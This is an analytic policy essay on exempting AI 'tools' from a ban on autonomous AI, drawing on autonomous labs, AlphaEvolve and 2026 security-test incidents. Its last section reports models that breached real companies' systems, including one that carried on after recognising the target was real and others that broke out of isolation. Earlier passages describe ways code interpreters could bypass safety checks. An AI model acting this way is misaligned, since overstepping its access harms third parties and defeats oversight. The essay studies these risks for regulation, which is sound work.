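New regulation takes years, so Aguirre proposes changing liability law first. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if the system qualified for a safe harbour by being weak, narrow, passive, below a computing threshold, or demonstrably safe and controllable. To claim a safe harbour, the developer would need a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor, except that credible estimates would be enough for the computing threshold.

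Aguirre calls a system passive only if it has very limited ability to act without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". That wording is a good model for a tool exemption, because it excludes an agent that someone has merely switched to advisory mode. But a narrow system also escapes the enhanced liability, however autonomous it is. Aguirre says that self-driving cars, for example, should keep only their existing regulation. An unattended laboratory might also escape the enhanced liability, with much less existing regulation to cover it. His tiers would address that gap once the regulator existed.

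The harbour for small systems could be even more generous. Aguirre would set its threshold at least ten times below the caps, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about a twentieth of that. If legislators chose the highest permitted threshold, a company could run such a model as an autonomous laboratory controller and stay in the safe harbour because the model was small. To prevent this, legislators would need to set the threshold much lower or deny this harbour to systems that operate dangerous equipment.

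### A model built to explain

Aguirre suggests two ways to make a capable system hard to turn into an agent. Developers could weaken its ability to plan, or they could build an "oracle" that avoids answering questions about what to do. In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. They want the model to explain the world, whereas developers train chatbots to imitate and please people.

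The proposal is more ambitious than Karnofsky's, which would omit the instruction to act. Bengio and colleagues want a model with no goals of its own. This could matter a great deal if a model with hidden goals might slant its answers, but it does less to stop a customer from building an agent around the model. A short program could ask the model which compound is most likely to be stable, send the answer to a robot, and repeat. The laboratory would then run itself even though the model was still only answering questions.

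Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. This may well make the agent safer, but no person takes part in the decision, so an exemption for the guardrail as a non-agentic model should not extend to the agent it supervises.

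### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people tend to turn tools into agents for two economic reasons. An agent is more useful because it does the work instead of describing it, and it can become more capable because it can choose what to learn from. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as given, whereas a model that picks its own experiments can test the compound whose result would teach it most, then use that result to choose the next one. If Branwen is right, a company that limits its model's autonomy will learn less and have to do more of the work itself, and rivals without the limit may pull ahead.

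A systems administrator's comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that carried Karnofsky's original critique, supports the claim about usefulness. He describes how he automates his own work. He first builds something that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He calls this a natural progression, but adds that it took long experience and many errors to learn to do it without making a mess. He automates to free his time for other things, not to compete for power.

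Companies also have a commercial incentive to build AI that acts alone. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general AI still mostly worked as an assistant, largely because it was not competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions. He thinks companies expect customers to pay far more for AI that replaces an employee than for AI that helps one. He quotes Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, which asked for founders whose agents would "automate the work entirely". If incompetence was the main thing keeping AI in an advisory role, that limit has been weakening. The attack on Hugging Face revealed that by July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in large groups. A laboratory's test is poor evidence of what ordinary businesses use, but it shows that a leading developer had gone well beyond assistants.

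Drexler disagrees with part of this argument, holding that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for a company choosing which market to enter, because it rarely makes that choice and loses almost nothing by taking a few days to think. It is much less plausible for a trading program or a laboratory that makes hundreds of small decisions a night. A legal limit on autonomy would come under the most pressure in that kind of routine work.

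### Whether a legal limit can hold

A limit won't necessarily fail under economic pressure. Regulators routinely restrict profitable activities, and Aguirre points to aviation, medicines and the transport of hazardous materials. In the essay's *Executive summary* he adds that societies have set firm limits on the bioengineering of humans. He also observes that armies have not produced cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. He concedes that the armies chose this restraint, and that the record of preventing great powers from building something they strongly want is not good.

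AI agents are also much easier to make than cloned soldiers. One commenter on Karnofsky's original post imagines a future in which a student could build a dangerous agent with $200 of computing power, and doubts that an agreement not to do so would survive. That seems right if anyone can run a powerful general model, but it is a weaker objection to a limit on exempted commercial systems. A drug company has premises, insurers and a licence it could lose, and its employees can report it. Karnofsky himself thought security measures were the proper way to stop people who rush to launch unsafe agents.

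A company may obey the limit and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a chemist approves two hundred syntheses a night, spends ten seconds on each and never refuses one. The laboratory is legally a tool, but it would run the same way if no approval were required. Human approval is just as ineffective in Yudkowsky's protein example, though the failure is more understandable, because people who can't evaluate a recommendation have little choice but to trust it. Feng and colleagues' warning about users who approve everything therefore applies to tools as well as to agents.

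How a developer trains an adviser can make this worse. If a developer scores a financial adviser program on the returns its clients actually earn, the program can raise its score by giving better advice or by becoming more persuasive, since good advice earns nothing if the client ignores it. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by optimising for the results that would follow if the client took a given action. The program's score then doesn't depend on whether the client agrees. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

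A tool exemption could require evidence that people use their power to refuse. The company could record how long each approval took and how often the chemist said no. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the chemist was careless, since the suggestions might be excellent, so auditors could also plant bad suggestions to see whether anyone caught them. If the chemist approved those too, the approval step would be adding nothing to safety, and the regulator could treat the laboratory as an autonomous system.

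## Laboratory robots run by narrow and by general models

Several research groups have built closed-loop laboratories that run without a chemist approving each experiment. People control them mostly by deciding in advance what the robots can reach and what the software can tell them to do. One of them, A-Lab, uses models that can only plan how to make inorganic powders and identify them. Others connect robots to a general language model. An exemption based on field of use would cover A-Lab and probably exclude the others, even where the general model has less freedom to act than A-Lab's models.

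### Four steps and the people around them

People can intervene around each of the loop's four steps: propose, execute, measure and update. Before the first run, they set the goal and decide which materials are available. After each proposal, a person can approve the batch, or a program can check it against fixed rules such as a maximum volume. Someone usually has to load bottles and clean parts, and can refuse to load a bottle. A scientist can check each measurement before the software learns from it.

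Human approval can become a formality, but a robot can't add a chemical that isn't on its shelf, even if a reviewer is persuaded to approve a plan that uses it. Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue, but they catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated.

### A-Lab's seventeen days

A-Lab, built by a group at Berkeley, makes compounds by mixing powders and heating them in a furnace. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that it ran for 17 days, tried 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 target compounds. These are the corrected figures, as the group originally claimed 41 of 58.

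People chose the target compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, then removed those containing radioactive, very rare or toxic elements and those likely to react with air. From the rest, they picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

One model proposed a recipe by finding the known compound most similar to the target and reusing its ingredients, much as a chemist would. It drew on 33,343 procedures extracted from published papers. A second model chose the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product. An instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on the crystals in it. A neural network estimated from this pattern which compounds were present. Another program checked the estimate by fitting a calculated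 pattern to the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement.

If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm called ARROWS³ planned further attempts. It first tried the same ingredients at a temperature 300 °C lower, to identify the compounds that formed before the final product. Powders tend to react two at a time, so the algorithm recorded which pairs had reacted and what they produced. It then looked for ingredients that would avoid very stable intermediate compounds, which leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the new route left 77 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step instead of 8, and the yield rose by about 70%. The record of pairs also let A-Lab skip recipes whose outcome it could already infer.

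The initial recipes produced 30 of the 36 compounds without this planning. ARROWS³ found better routes to nine targets, including six that the initial recipes had not produced at all.

During the run, staff loaded powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults, usually without stopping the rest of the laboratory. Little of this work let them influence the next recipe. They were close to observers on the scale from Feng and colleagues, even though the loop would have stopped without them.

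### How a mistaken claim got published

The article was first printed as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the Berkeley group had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, they judged the fit between the calculated and measured X-ray patterns too poor to rely on.

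The most common error, in 24 cases, was in how the atoms were arranged. The Materials Project lists crystals in which each element has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share positions at random, and chemists may have known about the random version for decades. The two versions can produce almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had probably made the known version in about two thirds of the claimed successes. Five of these were lead antimony oxides related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used in variant forms.

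Those five compounds also show a limit of the safety screening. The group excluded toxic elements, but its list contained only mercury and arsenic, so lead compounds remained eligible. The staff may well have handled the lead safely, but a regulator who read that a laboratory "excludes toxic materials" would need to see the list to know which materials it excludes.

The Berkeley group responded in 2026 with an *Author Correction*. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, it confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found that X-rays alone could not settle the other four. It dropped another compound, which it had mistakenly included in the training data. It also explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science, and changed the title to refer to "inorganic" materials.

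The two sides disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, but Leeman and colleagues count the disordered version as a known material. Under the looser definition, A-Lab probably made most of the materials it reported, but it probably discovered few or no new ones. Leeman and colleagues worked from data they traced off published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are final.

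The episode matters for exemptions because A-Lab acted on its own measurements. If the software mistakes one compound for another, it may record a success and stop trying, or store a false reaction in the database that guides later experiments, without anyone noticing at the time. Szymanski and colleagues may be right that the software identified the main compound in each sample reliably enough to guide the search. But Leeman and colleagues concluded that automated Rietveld refinement, the step meant to confirm the identification, was not yet reliable.

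People missed the problem too, although Szymanski and colleagues had analysed some of the poor fits by hand and the paper had passed peer review at *Nature*. The correction came more than two years after publication, by which time the original figures had entered the literature. A review of robot laboratories, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Another materials model, MatterGen, has drawn similar criticism. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper reporting that MatterGen predicted compounds from its own training data.

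The direct harm from A-Lab's errors was some mislabelled powder and a paper that overstated its results. The harm was small because people had limited the laboratory to ingredients that are stable in air and had chosen targets that were mostly oxides and phosphates, so safety did not depend on the software being right. An equally narrow and error-prone model with access to more dangerous ingredients could do more harm.

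### Coscientist

In the same year, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a system that connected laboratory equipment to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Coscientist used GPT-4 as a planner with four commands, which let it search the web, run code, look up technical documentation and start an experiment.

In one simple test, the planner was asked to colour every other line of a plate of small wells, and it wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot carried out correctly. In another, it had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid by measuring how they absorbed light. It succeeded, but only after a prompt to think about how different colours absorb light.

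The main test was to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. Boiko and colleagues supplied the chemicals and a robot with a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. The planner looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the program for the robot. It got the name of one command wrong, checked the documentation and fixed the error. The robot then ran the corrected program, and chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

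People moved the plates between instruments by hand, but Boiko and colleagues state that "no human decision-making was involved". A technician who only carries plates would satisfy a law that requires "human involvement", even though the technician controls nothing. A useful rule would specify which decisions a person has to make.

The group also tested Coscientist on Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate over the internet. GPT-4 could not use the laboratory's programming language unaided, so Boiko and colleagues gave it the documentation, and it then wrote working code to analyse a sample of caffeine. The equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, and the researchers concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. Although the bubble did not come from a planning error, a system that learns from its results has to cope with bad measurements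 too.

Coscientist differs from A-Lab most in how easily it can start using new equipment. Its model, GPT-4, learned to use two new devices by reading about them, whereas A-Lab's recipe model could not operate an unfamiliar instrument even with a manual. A list of approved tools is therefore a more important safeguard for a general model, but a company can make the list out of date in an afternoon by adding a tool.

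### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

By 2026, general models were running much larger experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other ingredients instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, robots mixed and incubated them, and an instrument measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each reaction made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

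The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that a team including Michael Jewett had recently achieved. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Both figures come from reactions in small tubes, but yields were much lower in the plates that the robots used for most of the work.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff adjusted stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
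| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer, analysis software, fuller data and the rival team's paper; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff introduced an expert-written rubric for choosing among designs |

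The numbers of plates and mixtures are less certain than the cost. The rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures. Smith and colleagues give 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in one place, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures. The discrepancy hardly affects the scientific result, but an inspector checking what an autonomous laboratory had done would want its logs as well as its publications.

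People decided most of what GPT-5 was allowed to do. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that people chose the problem, the objective and the experimental guardrails, and left the details of the designs to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every program that controlled the robots. GPT-5 filled in something like an order form, listing which ingredients should go into each well and how much of each.

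Before anything ran, a program checked that the ingredients on the form were in stock, that the volumes were allowed, and that the plate included enough repeats and controls. Some designs failed these checks, so the team asked for twice as many as it needed. This setup was more restrictive than Coscientist's, in which GPT-4 wrote the robot's instructions itself.

Two flawed plates still passed the check, and staff noticed the flaws only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein. The check mainly tested whether the robots could carry out a design, and they could carry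 out this one.

Smith and colleagues regard two bad plates in 480 as a good record, and it is for this experiment, where the mistakes wasted a few hours and some sugar. But the same error rate would be unacceptable in a laboratory where one wrong mixture could start a fire, so a regulator would have to consider how dangerous the materials are when judging whether an automatic check is adequate.

### The change in the fourth round

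Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the fourth round, after GPT-5 received internet access and a computer. The model, laboratory, objective and field of research stayed the same, so the added tools would not have triggered a review under an exemption defined by field.

The improvement did not come from the new tools alone. Staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and had given GPT-5 the rival team's paper. Buntz reports that Jewett told *Nature* the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own, and that it was hard to know how much his published work had helped. GPT-5 did make some good suggestions before it had the paper or internet access, such as replacing an expensive set of ingredients with cheaper ones, a substitution that was also central to Jewett's success.

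From the fourth round on, the team also gave GPT-5 access to the checking program. This is sensible, because a model that can test its own designs will waste fewer plates. An inspector would still want to confirm that GPT-5 could not edit the copy that checked designs before they reached the robots.

The team also varied the supervision. In the first three rounds, a second language model reviewed GPT-5's designs in the role of a senior scientist, and the team used its criticism to rank them. In the next two rounds, the team dropped this reviewer and chose at random from the designs that passed the automatic check. Costs kept falling. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewer's scores were related to the quality of the designs. The experiment aimed to make protein cheaply, so this result is weak evidence about safety, but it is a reason to test an AI reviewer before accepting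 it as a substitute for human approval.

OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment needed human oversight to improve protocols and handle ingredients, and that it optimised production of only one protein. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test showed clear production of six. The result suggests that a general model can run a long search within limits that people set, but it doesn't show that the model could have set up the search.

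### Other work in 2026

Not every laboratory is moving towards full autonomy. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compared a language model's synthesis plans with a person's, and people made the samples. The language model there is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because somebody reads its plan before anything goes into a furnace.

There are also technical reasons for keeping people involved. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), a review, describes mobile robots that synthesise a compound, analyse it and begin the next step without human input. But it describes autonomous work on inorganic materials as hard to extend, especially where it involves high temperatures, complex conditions or several stages of manufacture. Running this kind of automated work at scale remains an open problem. A limit on autonomy would restrict such laboratories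 little today, which might make it easier to pass now than after engineers solve these problems.

### When a general agent uses a narrow model

In many of these systems, one component has the specialised knowledge and another does the planning. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes agents that can search for published procedures, look up the properties of compounds and control robots. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* similarly describes language models as best suited to finding information, planning and using tools, while specialised models make calculations from the positions of atoms. It cautions that most such studies of catalysts are demonstrations with restricted tasks and substantial human oversight.

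Suppose a company sells a model that predicts whether a detergent enzyme will work in cold water. A biologist can type in an enzyme's sequence and read the score. A general agent can query the same model a thousand times as part of a longer process. It might read the literature, generate variants, score them with the enzyme model, have a robot laboratory make and test the best fifty, and use the measurements to generate more. The enzyme model's training, domain and calculations are the same in both cases, but when the agent uses it, it becomes part of a system that plans, acts and repeats.

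Knowing that the enzyme model was exempt would therefore provide almost no information about the system that uses it. The phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill doesn't address this case, because the agent can use the model unmodified. The model's developer may not know that an agent is using it, particularly if the company running the agent has downloaded the model onto its own computers.

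Such combinations also exist outside laboratories. *Speak to a Protein* describes Kosmos, a system that works for hours at a time, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code for each task. The paper still calls fully autonomous science a grand challenge and presents its own system as a collaborator for human researchers.

A-Lab shows that a system can be autonomous even if every part of it is narrow. One of its models suggests ingredients, another chooses a temperature and a third identifies crystals. Each takes in data and returns an answer, so each would count as a tool if a chemist used it on its own. Szymanski and colleagues describe A-Lab's autonomy as "an emergent quality by the sum of its automated components". A regulator who reviewed the components one at a time could approve them all without considering the laboratory they operate together.

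A-Lab would also be easy to hand over to a general model. It accepts jobs from people or "decision-making agents" through a software interface, so its owners could in principle replace ARROWS³ with a general model that submits the recipes.

A sensible rule would leave the enzyme model exempt and require a separate assessment of any system that combines it with a planner and equipment. The company that assembles the system would be responsible, since it knows what it has connected. Denying the exemption instead to any model that another program can call would go much too far, because scientists routinely call specialised software from scripts, and nearly all of it would lose the exemption.

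The regulator would then have to decide whether the combined system counts as general because GPT-5 does. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, GPT-5 could affect the equipment only by filling in a form for one type of reaction, so in practice the laboratory was at least as constrained as A-Lab. An exemption could cover such an arrangement while the form was the model's only way to act, and lapse when the model gained another, which at Ginkgo would have been in the fourth round.

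Ginkgo's experiment also shows a weakness in this otherwise attractive rule. In many of its notes on the results, GPT-5 suggested ingredients that were not on the permitted list. The team asked it to rank these suggestions, bought those that were commercially available, and added them to the list. This was good science, and people made the decision, but the model's suggestions had still widened its options without it touching the equipment. A limit on materials is only as strong as the procedure for adding new ones, so somebody who understands the hazards should approve each addition, and should not rely only on the model's explanation of why it is useful.

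### Conditions that a laboratory can impose

A cloud laboratory is a convenient place to apply such limits because its operator controls the equipment, whichever model the customer uses. Ginkgo already applies limits through operator-written programs, a stock list and automatic checks. In Coscientist's caffeine test, Emerald's software set many of the technical details. Neither operator needed to understand how the customer's model worked.

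The developers imposed some conditions of their own. Boiko and colleagues said that, because of safety concerns, they would release Coscientist's full code, data and prompts only after the United States had developed regulations for AI and its scientific uses. But they published a simpler version and noted that others could reproduce the results with existing software, so withholding the full code may have delayed others only briefly. OpenAI said that its work with Ginkgo might have implications for biosecurity, which it would assess under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

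Particular companies and researchers made these choices, and a competitor could choose differently. A ban could make the best of them conditions of exemption. A laboratory might have to keep a list of permitted materials, run an automatic check that its planning model cannot alter, and tell the regulator which model submits the experiments. It would need a new review before it added a class of materials, connected another tool, replaced the planner or removed a check. Routine changes to a recipe would need no review, since the loop exists to find better recipes.

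Human approval could be a further condition for dangerous work. Ginkgo ran 480 plates in six months by the lower count, fewer than three a day on average, so a person could at least have looked at each design. That person would probably not have checked every mixture on a plate with equal care, but some of the checks could be automated. For example, a program could have rejected the plate of glucose and ribose because it lacked the ingredients that every reaction needs.

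A cloud laboratory's operator can enforce these conditions against a customer, and has some reason to do so because it partly owns the equipment and bears part of the liability. But it may see only part of a project if the customer divides the work among several laboratories. A company that owns its robots has no separate operator, so the people who want faster results also maintain the list of materials and the checking program. An exemption for a private laboratory would therefore need an outside inspector to do what Ginkgo's staff did for OpenAI.

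## Code execution and network access

A code interpreter runs whatever program a model gives it, so nobody could list everything a model might do with one. The program can open files, start other software or send messages across a network, as long as the computer permits it. At Ginkgo, by contrast, staff could have listed everything GPT-5 was able to have the robots do, because the order form had a fixed number of boxes.

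A code interpreter is limited only by its environment: the files and programs on the machine, its network connections, and any passwords it can read. With an empty disk and no network, it is a powerful calculator, but on a machine that stores the password to a company's cloud account, it can do whatever the account holder could do from a keyboard. An exemption that listed "code execution" among a system's permitted tools would cover both cases.

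An interpreter can also make the rest of the list wrong. Suppose a laboratory gives its model an interpreter for analysing data, and a separate tool that checks each job before sending it to the robots. If the robots accept requests from any computer on the laboratory's network, a program in the interpreter could send them a job directly and skip the check. The list would not show that the model can operate the robots this way.

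### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Code execution also widens the range of problems a system can work on, as two Google DeepMind systems show. The older one, AlphaTensor, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they train AI models. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers with the schoolbook method and 49 with a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, reported that AlphaTensor had found a method that takes 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

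DeepMind's AlphaTensor would be an easy system to exempt. DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game and trained AlphaTensor to play it through trial and reward. According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing methods and rediscovered Strassen's algorithm. The researchers had designed its neural network around this one problem, so using it for another task, such as scheduling, would have required redesigning and retraining it. Its results were mathematical procedures, which people had to turn into software before they could save any time. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called these results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

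The newer system, AlphaEvolve, is harder to classify. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which language models edit programs, and computers then run and score them. The agent found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. But it also improved a scheduling rule for data centres and a circuit for a computer chip. It can work on any problem whose answers a program can score.

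### How AlphaEvolve's loop works

A person starts by writing the scoring program, which takes a proposed solution and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers meaning better solutions. The person also supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database to improve, along with others to serve as inspiration.
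2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and the text to replace it with. The original version used two of Google's general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
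5. It stores the program and its score in the database.

The user can order the tests from easiest to hardest so that bad programs fail before they use much computing time, since scoring a single program can take about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. When Novikov and colleagues stopped the system from building on earlier programs and gave the models the same starting program every time, the results got worse.

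Nobody approves individual edits. During a run, the user is close to an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, though they have already decided what counts as success. The marks in the starting program limit which text the models can change, but not what the new text does. A line inside a marked part could still open a network connection if the computer running it allows one.

People still put a lot of work into choosing the score. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the company's researchers set up most of their mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper about how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because starting a search is easier than working out what to reward. A user can redirect AlphaEvolve from packing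 spheres to speeding up AI by writing new scoring and starting programs, without retraining any model.

### Gains in AI training

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four engineering problems at Google.

| Problem | What AlphaEvolve tried to improve | Result | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Use of capacity in a simulation | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Performance on recent workloads that the search had not used |
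| A kernel (a small, heavily used program) for multiplying matrices when training Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Performance on input sizes that the search had not used |
| A kernel for attention, a core calculation in language models | Running time | 32% faster | Correctness for all possible inputs |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Area and power use | Removed some unnecessary bits | Correctness of the circuit |

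In the second result, AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to propose edits that made Gemini faster to train. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so improving Gemini would improve AlphaEvolve. They suggest training the next generation of models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

This is a problem for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Casar says his bill targets. Many problems in AI development can be scored automatically, so a system that can only handle such problems may not be as safely narrow as a drafter might expect. An engineer can measure how long a training run takes, how much memory it needs, and how many test questions the finished model gets right. In the example that Novikov and colleagues use to explain their prompts, the language models redesign an image classifier to make it more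 accurate.

The thresholds in the treaty from Scher and colleagues would not capture this improvement, because the faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time and leaves a training run's FLOP total unchanged. A developer with 16 chips could therefore do more training on them in the same time. The treaty's restrictions on research might cover the search that found the kernel, but inspectors would have to know what AlphaEvolve was working on.

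### How much the gains matter

An obvious objection is that a 1% saving, which shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days, is not an intelligence explosion. The two figures for the Gemini kernel imply that it accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. It would take 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues themselves describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months. Other design tools later independently found the same unnecessary bits in the circuit.

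For every one of these results, Google's engineers also chose the problem, checked the solution and decided to use it. Casar's description of recursive self-improvement leaves no role for people, so AlphaEvolve didn't meet it in 2025.

This seems a fair judgement of the 2025 results, but it is a risky basis for a permanent exemption. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, AlphaEvolve is now a core part of Google's infrastructure and is regularly used to design its next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), a task that had previously taken people months. Google also sells access to it. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, used it to train and run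 its models of molecular forces roughly four times faster.

These are a vendor's success stories, and the update doesn't explain how the customers measured their gains. Klarna's code probably also had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had been tuning for years. Still, doubling training speed is a much larger gain than saving 1%, and a law that exempted AlphaEvolve because its gains were small would need to specify who keeps measuring them.

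Having a human deploy the AI's output is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An engineer with a kernel that is 23% faster and passes every test has no reason to reject it, because the engineer is checking whether it works, not whether AI development should go faster. A ban could add that second check at deployment by requiring developers to notify the regulator before they use an improvement found by AI to train a frontier model.

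The regulator could also look at the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve's goal is written in code that an inspector can read, whereas a language model's goals are hard to establish. A program that measures the training time of a language model is easy to recognise, and an exemption could exclude searches with goals like that. It could not exclude every search that helps AI indirectly. The better scheduling rule freed computers for all of Google's work, including AI training, and excluding scheduling would exclude much of ordinary computer science.

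### Security tests that reached real companies

AlphaEvolve's contribution to AI training depends on how people use its programs. Other risks arise while a program is running and depend on what its computer can access. In 2026, several developers found that they had misjudged this access.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Each model had the bounded task of finding a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,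 the outside firm that ran it. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

A week later, Meta disclosed the misconfigured test that Sanders's office cites in support of the bill. Meta blamed the error on Irregular, according to CTV News. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would issue "a full retrospective".

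Google's case became public last, although it dated from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), published by Axios, described Google as one of the only AI developers that had not yet disclosed a lapse. Google then confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a test that Irregular ran. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken their websites for part of the test (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Irregular said this was the same problem that had affected the other developers, and that it had since fixed it.

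Three companies' separately trained models reached outside systems during tests at the same firm, which is good evidence that the environment mattered independently of the model. OpenAI's case was different because its models broke out of an environment that was actually isolated, whereas Anthropic says its models used a connection that was already open.

The models still differed in what they did next. Anthropic reports that the oldest of its three, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real company. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped once it worked out that its target was real, and Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. By the time a model recognises a real company and stops, however, it has already got in. Anthropic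 warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. A developer has an obvious interest in blaming the harness rather than its model, and the conduct of Opus 4.7 is another reason not to accept this assessment fully. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If the assessment is mostly right, it strengthens the case for regulating context, because a model with no hostile goal can do real damage when people are mistaken about where it is running.

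Anthropic also ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses on its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. An approval of Claude as the public uses it would therefore have been a poor guide to the system in the tests, even where the model was the same.

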